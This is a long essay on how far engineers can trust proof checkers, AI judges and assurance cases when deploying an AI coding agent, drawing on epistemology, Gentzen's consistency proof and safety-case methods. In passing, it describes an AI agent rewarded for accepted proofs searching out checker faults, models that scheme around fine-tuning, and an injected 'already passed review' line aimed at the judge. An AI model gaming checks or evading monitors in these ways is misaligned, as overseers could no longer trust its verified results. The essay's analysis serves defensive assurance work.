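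Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. His candidates are perception, memory, introspection and reasoning. Lean's kernel is not basic, because people can check its results against other checkers or, for short proofs, by hand. The workspace judge is not basic either, because a program can compare the disk before and after a task. The company can therefore argue that both are reliable without circularity, although it still depends on perception and reasoning, as its critics do. An AI adviser is closer to being basic if people can assess its honesty only by consulting similar advisers.

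Jonathan Vogel showed in 2000 how easily circular support can produce a glowing result. A driver who has never checked her fuel gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge said "full" and the tank was full, so the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The company would be doing the same if it reasoned about every test task like this:

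1. The judge reported no outside write.
2. So there was no outside write.
3. So the judge was right.

After 10,000 tasks the judge would have a perfect record, and nobody would have looked at a disk.

Vogel used the gauge example against theories on which a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends to any theory on which a source can give knowledge before one knows that the source is reliable, because such a theory seems to make it too easy to know that the source is reliable. A theory that instead requires knowledge of reliability first faces the regress again.

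One response is that valid reasoning does not always pass justification on to its conclusion. Waxman's *Did Gentzen Prove the Consistency of Arithmetic?* states a condition, accepted by many philosophers, that deducing a conclusion gives it no new support if a person's justification for a premise depends on justification for that conclusion. The company has no reason to believe line 2 unless it already has reason to trust the judge, so deducing line 3 gives it no new support. Alston's case differs because he thinks a person can trust their eyes without prior reasons. It is hard to see why the same default trust should extend to a language model with a set of grading instructions.

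### Unearned entitlement

Crispin Wright proposed in 2004 that people may rely on some things without evidence for them. In one version, a person who undertakes an inquiry is entitled to trust what it presupposes if there is no sufficient reason to believe the presupposition is false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

The consistency of Lean's logic is a good candidate. Nobody has derived a contradiction from the logic, and the known consistency proofs assume large infinite sets whose existence is no more certain than the logic's consistency. The AI judge fails the second condition because an engineer can plant an outside write and see whether the judge reports it. This test presupposes that the engineer knows where she put the file, which is much more certain than the judge's reliability. The Lean kernel of early July 2026 met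 the first condition until people published proofs of a contradiction that it accepted.

Critics of entitlement object that it shows only that trusting a premise is reasonable, not that the premise is likely to be true. This distinction matters especially for a company that deploys an AI agent, because the agent may overwrite a customer's files even if the company was entitled to its assumptions.

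### Would the evidence have looked the same?

Vogel's driver goes wrong because her record would have been perfect even if the gauge were broken. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, uses Bertrand Russell's example of a woman who reads two o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, but the clock would have looked the same at a single glance whether or not it was running. She could have discovered that it had stopped by looking again five minutes later.

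These cases suggest a practical test, which is to ask whether the evidence would have looked the same if the tool were broken. Rushby recommends a more exact version, in which engineers compare how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Because a tool can be broken in many ways, the company has to ask about particular faults.

| Evidence that a tool works | A fault that would probably have changed it | A fault that would have left it the same |
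|---|---|---|
| The judge passes all 10,000 runs | raising frequent false alarms | missing every outside write |
| The judge gives the same verdicts on a second reading | random slips | always missing writes that go through links |
| The judge reports all 50 outside writes that engineers planted | missing writes of the planted kinds | missing writes of other kinds |
| A second checker accepts the proof that Lean's kernel accepted | a fault in Lean's kernel alone that this proof exploits | faults that let the same false proof through both |
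| Nobody has found a contradiction in Peano arithmetic | a contradiction with a short proof | a contradiction whose shortest proof is too long to find |

The second row is circular in Alston's sense, since the judge is checking itself. It is still some evidence, because the second reading could have contradicted the first. Something similar is true of proof assistants that check proofs about themselves. A kernel that accepted everything would accept a proof of its own correctness, so acceptance is no evidence against that fault. But when Mario Carneiro used Lean to verify his own Lean checker, the attempt uncovered a soundness bug. A subtle fault can therefore block such a proof even when the correctness of the program checking it is in question.

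The test does not refute the skeptic, because engineers have to rely on what they know about kernels to judge how a broken one would behave, and a sufficiently thorough deception would leave all their evidence unchanged. Even eyesight would fail the test if it had to pass against every imaginable fault. The test is useful for comparing the evidence behind particular tools and for deciding what the company should do next, such as planting writes that go through links.

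### Does a stronger theory add anything?

The same test casts doubt on many consistency proofs. Let S be a theory that proves everything T proves and more. A contradiction in T would also be a contradiction in S, so

if S is consistent, then T is consistent.

If T were inconsistent, S would be too, so anyone who knows this should be at least as confident that T is consistent as that S is. Suppose S proves Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. If S is consistent, Con(T) is true, by the same argument that shows the safety theorems of a consistent theory are true. But someone who believes S is consistent can already conclude that T is consistent without the proof, so the proof adds nothing for a person whose only ground is S. S would also prove Con(T) if T were inconsistent, because S would then be inconsistent and prove every statement.

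Waxman makes a related point about the usual argument that a theory is consistent because its axioms are true. Formalizing this argument requires adding principles about truth to the theory. Anyone who accepts the enlarged theory presumably already believes it is consistent, and so believes the original theory is consistent too. Chow (2011), in *Are the proofs of con(PA) circular?*, describes a mathematician in this position. She would normally say that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent because the natural numbers exist, but she has started to worry that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, or even more.

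The argument depends on the premise that S contains T, which is not always obvious. Lean's logic looks very different from set theory, so Carneiro's consistency proof had to show how to interpret Lean's types as sets. Someone who trusts set theory with inaccessible cardinals but has never thought about Lean learns from this interpretation that Lean is no riskier than the theory she already trusts. Set theorists' long experience with that theory then gives her reason to trust Lean too.

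### How much Gentzen's proof is worth

Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent avoids the argument about stronger theories, because the theory it uses does not contain PA. That theory allows induction up to ε₀, just beyond the ordinals for which PA can justify induction, but only for properties that a program can check. Whether the proof gives a better reason to believe in PA depends on whether that induction principle has independent support.

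Alfred Tarski reportedly joked that Gentzen's consistency proof had raised his confidence in arithmetic "by an epsilon", a mathematician's term for a tiny amount. Waxman finds the most explicit charge of circularity in a 1994 essay by Wright. Wright argued that following the proof requires understanding the ordinals up to ε₀, and that this understanding builds on the natural numbers, so anyone who trusts the proof has already given up doubting that the concept of natural number is coherent.

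Waxman replies that "understanding the natural numbers" has two meanings here. A person can understand the numbers well enough for Gentzen's restricted induction but not for PA's induction, which covers every property that PA's language can express. He also shows that Gentzen's proof changes what people can reasonably believe. Before 1936, someone could reasonably hold that PA was inconsistent but Gentzen's assumptions were consistent, or that PA's induction was riskier than Gentzen's. Nobody who knows the proof can reasonably hold either view.

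But Waxman doubts that anyone has a good reason to accept Gentzen's assumptions without having a more direct reason to accept PA. He considers three well-known outlooks on mathematics that might supply one:

- Finitism avoids treating the numbers as a completed infinite collection. On the standard account it justifies only primitive recursive arithmetic, which is too weak.
- Predicativism forbids defining a set by reference to a collection that contains it. Its usual form takes PA for granted, and a version that starts from finitist arithmetic is again too weak.
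- Constructivism requires a method for constructing whatever one claims exists. Its standard arithmetic can't prove Gentzen's principle either, and a simple translation already turns proofs in PA into proofs in that arithmetic. Stronger constructive theories justify the principle, but they include this arithmetic as well.

Waxman calls his conclusion tentative and admits he has no decisive argument for it. He also assumes that reasons for accepting a theory come from a general outlook of this kind. The other side starts from a more specific doubt. According to another message in *Are the proofs of con(PA) circular?*, a mailing-list discussion about the foundations of mathematics, Gentzen's proof could be "immensely valuable" to someone who isn't sure that every formula of arithmetic picks out a well-defined collection of numbers. *Gentzen's consistency proof* (2018), a later message to the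 same list, adds that a skeptic uneasy about infinite sets and arithmetical truth can still accept the explicit constructions in Gentzen's first version of the proof.

Such a person still needs a reason to believe the induction principle, and the natural one is the argument that every decreasing sequence of nested lists ends. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the principle, so any argument for the principle must go beyond PA somewhere. The argument about lists does so when it applies induction on the depth of nesting to a claim about every decreasing sequence, which no program can check case by case. A skeptic who distrusts induction on complicated claims may object to this step. The proof therefore helps someone most if they find the claim about lists more convincing than PA's general induction rule, and helps little if they accept both for the same reason. The dispute does not affect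 a guard simple enough to prove safe in primitive recursive arithmetic.

### Exchanging a new claim for an old one

An engineer who wants assurance about a guard needs proof to provide a different benefit. Kang and Kim describe this benefit as replacing a new claim about one system with older claims that many proofs share. They think this is all that verification offers, and that it is very valuable.

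Kang and Kim's official definition of assurance does not fit this argument well. They count a statement as assured only when a derivation of it is available, and they allow no degrees of assurance. In their terms, a system that has passed every test but has no safety proof is a lucky guesser. But the consistency of a theory is also a claim about infinitely many cases, and much of the evidence for it is that a century of proofs has produced no contradiction. Under the strict definition, that record provides no assurance about the next proof. A stronger theory may supply a derivation of consistency, but this adds nothing for someone who has no separate reason to trust the stronger theory. Kang and Kim can call one unproved statement better than another only if support comes in degrees.

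If justification can come in degrees, replacing a claim with a proof strengthens the justification when the proof's remaining premises are together more credible than the claim. The file-access guard is a favorable case because there are endless possible paths and tests cover very few of them. The only premises specific to this system are a short definition of "outside" and a description of file operations, and people can examine both.

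The exchange may not be a gain in these situations:

- The original claim is easy to check. If the agent can write only to 40 fixed file names, an engineer can try all 40, and a proof in Lean would bring in a kernel and a set of definitions for little benefit.
- The premises about this system are harder to believe than the original claim. The model of the human body needed to prove a DNA sequence harmless is an example.
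- The shared premise earned its reputation under easier conditions. Most people who used Lean's kernel over the years were not trying to deceive it, so their experience says little about proofs by an agent that gains from any fault.
- Many systems depend on the same premise. A thousand companies that rely on one kernel can all be wrong on the same day, whereas a thousand separate test campaigns are less likely to fail together.

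The last of these has a compensating advantage. When someone finds a fault in the shared kernel, its developers can fix it once and every company can rerun its proofs, whereas no single fix could repair a thousand test campaigns.

### Can a case with unverified tools be indefeasible?

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building assurance cases, requires the justification to be indefeasible. Rushby's strict 2017 version requires a case so thorough that no new information could change the assessment or, more realistically, that nobody can imagine any that would. Engineers have to find every defeater, a specific doubt that would invalidate a step in the argument, and provide evidence against it. One of his examples, for verification evidence, is that the theorem prover might be unsound.

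Taken literally, "might be" rules out every case that uses a theorem prover, since any prover might be unsound. Evidence that a prover is sound would come from other tools, which might also be faulty. Rushby stops this regress with a threshold. Once engineers judge the evidence for a basic claim to be strong enough, they treat the claim as settled and reason from it deductively. An unverified tool can therefore support a case if the evidence for the tool is strong enough, but someone has to decide where to set the threshold.

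Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, require engineers to consider and counter all reasonable doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy. Engineers record the doubts they cannot resolve and estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would cause. The case will have to go back for review because of some of these doubts, while others may be acceptable or unavoidable.

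Bloomfield and Rushby also explain how a case can use knowledge that it does not establish. In an example they adapt from the safety researcher C. Michael Holloway, a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. They would have experts develop and review the research on young men's driving as a theory, separate from the argument about Tim. The argument would then cite the theory, with side claims that it is credible and that it applies to Tim. Who wrote and reviewed the theory, and how it has been used before, count as support for its credibility. The coding agent's company could treat Lean's logic in the same way.

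By this standard, a case that rests on unverified tools can be indefeasible, although much depends on what counts as "credible". Suppose a company deployed its agent in June 2026 because Lean's official kernel had accepted an AI-written proof about the guard. A kernel fault was an obvious possibility and the company's case did not address it, so the case fell short even though nobody had yet found the faults of that summer. Suppose another company had also used a second checker, kept the exported proof, planned to recheck it after every kernel update, and arranged to suspend the agent if the proof failed. The news of the faults in July would have given this company work to do, but it would not have shown that the decision to deploy was a mistake.

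The testing leg is harder to defend. If the engineers never tested the judge on writes through links, there is a credible doubt about the judge that could change the decision. A favorable result on 10,000 tasks does not resolve that doubt, but comparing the disk before and after each task would. No such check exists for a judge of honesty or intent, so the doubt about it stays on record as a risk. Calling that risk unavoidable doesn't make it acceptable, since the company can decide not to deploy.

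Bloomfield and Rushby's standard concerns the decision to deploy, so the same evidence can be enough in one setting and not in another. If the agent works on a disposable copy of the customer's files, a small chance of an outside write might not change anyone's mind about deploying it, but it might if the same server also holds medical records.

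## Calculating the confidence that is left when a tool may be wrong

Suppose the coding agent's company has recorded the doubt that its proof checker might have accepted an invalid proof. It now has to work out how much this doubt matters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula. They point out that when an expert calculates how likely a disaster is, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the failure and A for "the argument is sound". Then

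P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a verification report says that a system fails on one task in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the verifier is wrong, and if it is, the system fails on one task in a hundred. Then

P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the reported rate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Improving the reported rate to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. If the report says that failure is impossible, as a proof does, the first term is zero and the second is unchanged.

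Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary estimates, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than reported. But if the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw probably means that the true risk is higher too.

### How often are arguments wrong?

Estimates of P(not A) are necessarily rough. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

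The main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument needed about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

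The safety argument had a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody could have observed anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. After repairing the gap, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. The argument's conclusion was true even though the argument was flawed, so P(X | not A) can be far below 1. Ord and colleagues consider this term the hardest to estimate.

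The company is better placed than the physicists because it can test its system. In the first example, the figure of one in 100,000 is an average of two possibilities, that the system fails once in a billion tasks or that it fails once in a hundred. A system that fails once in a hundred tasks would have only about a four in 100,000 chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure, so 1,000 clean tasks would almost rule out that possibility.

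A lower failure rate is harder to exclude. If the system fails at rate r when the verifier is wrong, then after n clean tasks the second term is roughly

0.001 × r × (1 − r)ⁿ.

This is largest when r is about 1/n. For 10,000 clean tasks, the worst case is about four in 100 million, whereas the tests alone supported only a bound of three in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the tests would reveal failures even when the proof is wrong. That assumption is false if the proof and the AI judge both miss writes through links. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related method, conservative Bayesian inference, which combines prior confidence that a system has no faults with a limited record of failure-free operation.

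### Finding the weakest premise

Ord and colleagues divide A into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model derived from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). Treating C as independent of the others gives

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The theory was good enough, but the designers' model left out the contribution of one isotope, lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the theory was missing radioactive heating, which nobody then knew about.

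The company can divide its proof leg similarly. The figures below are invented, and "harm" means at least one customer suffers an outside write within a year.

| What might be wrong | Chance that it is wrong | Chance of harm if it is | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's logic is inconsistent | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| The kernel accepted an invalid proof | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| The definition of "outside" omits a case | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
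| The running guard differs from the model | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

The total risk is about 1.9%, ignoring the small chance that two premises fail together. A perfect kernel would reduce it by only 0.01 percentage points, while halving the chance of a mismatch between guard and model would reduce it to about 1.2%. The company should therefore spend its next month on the running guard, unless another improvement would take much less work. The third column matters as much as the second because a failed premise may have little effect on the guard. An inconsistency in Lean's logic, for example, would be unlikely to make a simple guard misbehave.

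### Two checkers with related faults

Suppose two proof checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both accept a bad proof with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's errors have a cause that affects both, such as a misunderstanding of the same rule. The shared cause alone lets through

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001,

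or one bad proof in 10,000. The remaining, independent errors add less than one in a million.

Having different people write the checkers does not ensure independence. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical missile-defense system. The students worked from the same specification without cooperating, and each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

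The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if failures were independent, and on the worst inputs eight failed at once. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision.

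Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 why even programmers who never influence each other should expect this. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. For two versions written separately, the chance that both fail on a random input is

average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x).

If the checkers failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only the first term on the right, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common. Suppose 1% of bad proofs are tricky, and each checker wrongly accepts a tenth of these and none of the others. Each checker's overall error rate is then 0.001. Both err on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all bad proofs, which is again one in 10,000, though neither developer copied from the other.

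Checkers that use different methods may tend to fail on different inputs, which reduces the overlap between their failures and can even make joint failures rarer than they would be if the checkers failed independently. This difference in methods is a better reason to combine a proof with tests than simply having two checks.

### What a second leg adds to an argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, apply similar reasoning to the legs of an assurance case. They treat confidence as the subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt as 1 minus confidence. How two confidence figures should be combined depends on what the legs do. The table shows the results of their rules for legs with confidence 95% and 90%.

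| Relation between the legs | Rule | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim needs both, and they are independent | multiply the confidences | 85.5% |
| The claim needs both, and their relation is unknown | add the doubts | at least 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, independently | multiply the doubts | 99.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but the weaker adds nothing new | take the higher confidence | 95% |
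| Each covers half of the situations | average the confidences | 92.5% |

The third rule is attractive to a company with a proof and a set of tests, but its error can be large when the legs are weak. If two legs each give 49% confidence, the rule gives 74% for the pair. The true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the legs remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones.

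The claim of independence also needs support. If the company is only 90% sure of it, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This is too pessimistic if the only doubt is about independence, because the stronger leg alone gives 95% even if the second leg is redundant. Averaging the two cases, 99.5% with probability 0.9 and 95% with probability 0.1, gives about 99%.

Dependence between claims can be easy to miss in a diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that must keep tasks apart in both time and memory. These are logically separate claims, but one operating-system kernel may enforce both kinds of separation.

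In 2007 Bev Littlewood and David Wright analyzed an idealized safety case with one leg based on testing and another on verification. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on each other, and derived formulas from it instead of only trying out numbers. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. They also found cases in which an entirely favorable second leg reduced confidence. They did not say how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

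The coding agent can show how such a thing is possible. Suppose that after the clean tests the company is 95% confident that its guard works. In the other 5% of cases, a mistake in the definition means that no path ever counts as "outside", and the judge uses the same definition. Proving a theorem about a working guard is difficult, so with a correct definition the engineers would succeed 60% of the time. With the empty definition, the proof is trivial and always succeeds. The engineers then report success. The probability that the guard works is now

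(0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.57 / 0.62 ≈ 92%.

Confidence has fallen from 95% to 92% because the proof was more likely to succeed if something was wrong. The engineers can remove the problem by trying to prove the same theorem about a guard that refuses nothing. If the definition is empty, that proof will succeed too.

### When someone is looking for the fault

An error rate of one in 1,000 describes how often a checker fails on inputs drawn in a particular way. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, so their error rates do not apply when an attacker chooses an input that makes the checker fail.

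Suppose a random bad proof gets past both checkers one time in 10,000. A program that submits 30,000 varied bad proofs has about a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted, without using any information about how the checkers work. An attacker who reads their source code can search far more efficiently. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof also conducts this kind of search, even if nobody intends it to.

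Against an attacker, the company needs to know whether an exploitable fault exists and whether the attacker can find it. Suppose a determined attacker has a 30% chance of finding an exploitable fault in each checker, and one file can contain both exploits. Even if the faults are unrelated and the two chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. This is 90,000 times the one-in-a-million figure. The Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture got past two checkers in this way, through unrelated faults.

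An attacker can also raise the risk that Ord and colleagues' formula gives. In the first example, P(X | not A) was one in a hundred because few ordinary tasks triggered the failure. If an attacker can trigger it at will, that term rises to nearly 1 and the total risk rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. Passing tests on ordinary tasks does little to lower this risk. Monitoring faces the same difficulty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that people who carry out cyberattacks try to avoid detection, which makes it hard to claim that monitoring will detect every new kind of attack.

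### Putting numbers on an AI safety case

That paper, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, is a detailed attempt to calculate confidence in a safety case for a frontier AI system. It examines part of an argument that the system poses no risk from novel cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues proceed as follows:

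1. They divide the claim into three subclaims. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more, and the system goes offline within another. A side claim says that these activities follow one another without delay.
2. They look for defeaters. For example, a company might not follow its emergency procedure under commercial pressure.
3. They estimate how likely defeaters are to hold. Fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each gives a probability, sees a summary of the others' answers, and may revise its own, for up to five rounds.
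4. They assign a probability to each subclaim given its evidence. For illustration, they assume 0.6 for detection, 0.9 for revision and 0.8 for going offline.
5. They combine these with figures for the side claims. Multiplying gives a confidence of 0.2. Adding the doubts gives a total above 1, which they report as a confidence of 0.
6. They work backwards from a target. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of its seven components needs about 99.3%.

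The AI panel did not supply the probabilities in step 4. Barrett and colleagues used the panel on eight defeaters from a published template for such cases. It assigned probabilities between 62% and 73% to seven of them, and 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of these defeaters before deployment.

Across ten runs, the panel's average answers usually varied by only four to seven percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence of accuracy. Better evidence comes from a trial on 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. Those questions had known answers, but few developers have a record of how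 often emergency procedures fail at AI companies.

The final figure of 0.2 also depends on the subclaims being independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that they are, because the same staff and budget may support all three activities.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods of this general kind for NASA. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then varied them to look for implausible results. They found counterexamples to nine methods. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for variation.

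Some methods hid missing or unfavorable evidence, and some gave results that depended on how the analyst divided the hazards. A method that averages confidence over hazards can do both. If a case covers 20 hazards, with full confidence about 19 and none about the last, the average is 95%. If the engineers split one of the 19 into ten smaller hazards, the average rises to 97% although the system is no safer.

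Graydon and Holloway found little evidence in the methods' favor. Most inventors had offered one example with a plausible answer. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, whose judgments differed from the method's results by about one step on a five-point scale. The students' repeated judgments of the same argument varied by almost as much. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Many practitioners seem to share their caution. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

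Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they apply numbers only after checking that an argument is logically sound and its defeaters have been answered. A case with no support for one of its 20 hazards would fail at that stage, so the gap could not be hidden in an average. This answers the objection about missing evidence but does not show that the numbers for the remaining cases are accurate.

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier rules for calculating confidence can give very low values for large arguments. In an example from their 2022 report, every step of an argument has four premises, each with 99% confidence. Multiplying gives 0.96 for a claim one level up, 0.85 at the second level, 0.52 at the third and 0.07 at the fourth. Aircraft with large and elaborate safety arguments are nevertheless very safe, partly because a false premise rarely causes an accident by itself. For example, a control system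 recalculates its commands many times a second and often corrects a small error before it matters. Low confidence that every premise is true is therefore compatible with a low risk of harm. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these rules for general use but kept them for certain kinds of step.

They had already advised engineers to use the results mainly for comparison. If the calculation underestimates confidence in every argument in the same way, it can still show which of two arguments is stronger. But the underestimate varies between arguments. Replacing one large, doubtful step with several small, well-supported ones adds premises, which can lower the calculated confidence even when the new argument is better. Engineers can correct for this with an adjustment factor chosen by judgment, but the comparison may then reflect little more than that choice.

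Refusing to use numbers has drawbacks too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also recall that before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

Comparing premises within one argument is more defensible than comparing whole arguments, because it does not require an accurate total. In the company's table, the mismatch between guard and model contributes 150 times as much risk as the kernel. The engineers would probably still be right to examine the running guard first even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the agent wrote the proof and had been rewarded for getting it accepted, they would need a new estimate for the kernel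 before relying on that ranking.

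## How engineers and AI developers decide which tools to rely on

Engineers in aviation, carmaking and industrial control had to decide which tools to trust long before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI system. Their compilers, test programs and analyzers have faults, and nobody has proved most of these tools correct. These industries use tool qualification, a procedure for deciding how much evidence a project needs about a tool before relying on its output. The evidence required depends mainly on what harm a fault in the tool could do and whether anyone would notice it, and much less on how likely the fault is.

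### How three industries classify tools

Aviation engineers follow DO-330, a 2011 standard. They must qualify a tool if it replaces or shortens a required activity and nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and how serious a failure of the aircraft's software could be, from catastrophic (Level A) to minor (Level D).

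| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers also use its result to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A faulty code generator can introduce errors into the software, whereas a faulty test tool does harm only if the software already has an error for it to miss. At TQL-1, developers have to build the tool about as carefully as Level A software. At TQL-5, users mainly specify what they need the tool to do and show that it does so in their own setting, without examining its design. The middle row would apply to the coding agent's company if it skipped other checks on the guard because of the Lean proof.

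IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, contributes nothing to the running program. A T2 tool, such as a test harness, can fail to reveal a defect but cannot introduce one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce a defect. Engineers assess how much they rely on each T2 or T3 tool and how it might fail. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool meets its specification. Lean's kernel and the AI judge would both be T2 tools, and the compiler that builds the guard would be T3.

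ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, takes more account of how people use a tool. Engineers answer two questions:

1. Could a malfunction introduce an error into the product, or fail to detect one? If not, the tool impact is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.
2. How confident are the engineers that they would prevent or detect the malfunction? High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3.

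The answers determine the tool confidence level, or TCL. A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool gets the same number as its TD rating, so TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3. Despite the name, a higher level means the tool needs more evidence.

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. Engineers can qualify other tools with a record of past use, an evaluation of the tool's development process, validation against its requirements, or proof that its developers followed a safety standard. For TCL3 tools used on the most hazardous vehicle functions, ISO 26262 recommends the last two methods more strongly.

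### The proof checker and the AI judge under ISO 26262

The coding agent's company can ask the same questions about its tools that a carmaker would. Lean's kernel could accept an invalid proof, and the judge could miss an outside write, so both are TI2. Their detection ratings depend on what else the company does to prevent or catch such errors.

| Tool and arrangement | Would anyone notice a wrong result? | Rating | Level |
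|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel alone, on a proof the agent wrote | probably not | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Lean's kernel, with a second checker and a recheck after every update | usually | TD2 | TCL2 |
| AI judge alone | probably not | TD3 | TCL3 |
| AI judge, with a program that compares the disk before and after each task | almost always | TD1 | TCL1 |

Both tools need the heaviest qualification as the company first used them. With a second checker added, the judge needs heavier qualification than the checkers, because nothing else examines its verdicts. Rating the two checkers TD2 is a matter of opinion, but an engineer who remembers the false proof that passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda in August 2026 would hesitate to claim TD1.

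The disk comparison lowers the judge to TCL1, the lowest tool confidence level, without improving the judge itself. A judge that looks for dishonesty would stay at TCL3 because it has no such check.

A tool's reputation does not affect its classification. A kernel that thousands of people have relied on, if used alone, gets the same level as a language model released last week. Reputation matters at the next stage, when the engineers choose a qualification method, but a record of past use counts only for the same version in comparable use. Lean's developers changed the kernel repeatedly in the summer of 2026, so its earlier record does not transfer automatically. If the company rents its judge from a provider that updates the model every few weeks, the judge will rarely have such a record.

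That leaves validation as the practical method for the judge. Besides the test with planted outside writes, the company should try abnormal inputs, such as a truncated record or a file containing the sentence "this run has already passed review". The engineers would have to repeat the validation whenever the model or grading instructions change.

### Recording why a step deserves trust

The assurance case has to include the results of this work. In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon complained that authors often mixed the reasons a system was safe with the reasons for trusting the evidence, which made the arguments long and both sets of reasons hard to follow. They proposed writing a safety argument and a separate confidence argument, joined at assurance claim points. In the Goal Structuring Notation, authors mark each of these points with a small square on a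 link in the diagram.

In the coding agent's case, the company could put claim points on these links:

- From the claim "the guard refuses every path outside the workspace" to the Lean proof. The confidence argument would cover the version of the kernel, the second checker, and the engineers' failed attempt to prove the same theorem about a guard that refuses nothing.
- From the top claim about the agent to the claim about the guard. Here the engineers would explain how they know that every write goes through the guard.
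- From the claim about the guard to the definition of "outside". They would list the links, deletions and other awkward cases they considered.

At each point, the writers of the argument list the gaps in their knowledge, which Hawkins and his colleagues call assurance deficits, and explain why the remaining ones are acceptable. The confidence argument also relies on evidence, so somebody has to decide when to stop asking for further support.

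Assurance 2.0 includes doubts in the main argument and calls them defeaters. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that people writing an assurance case can keep refuted defeaters in it, usually hidden, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

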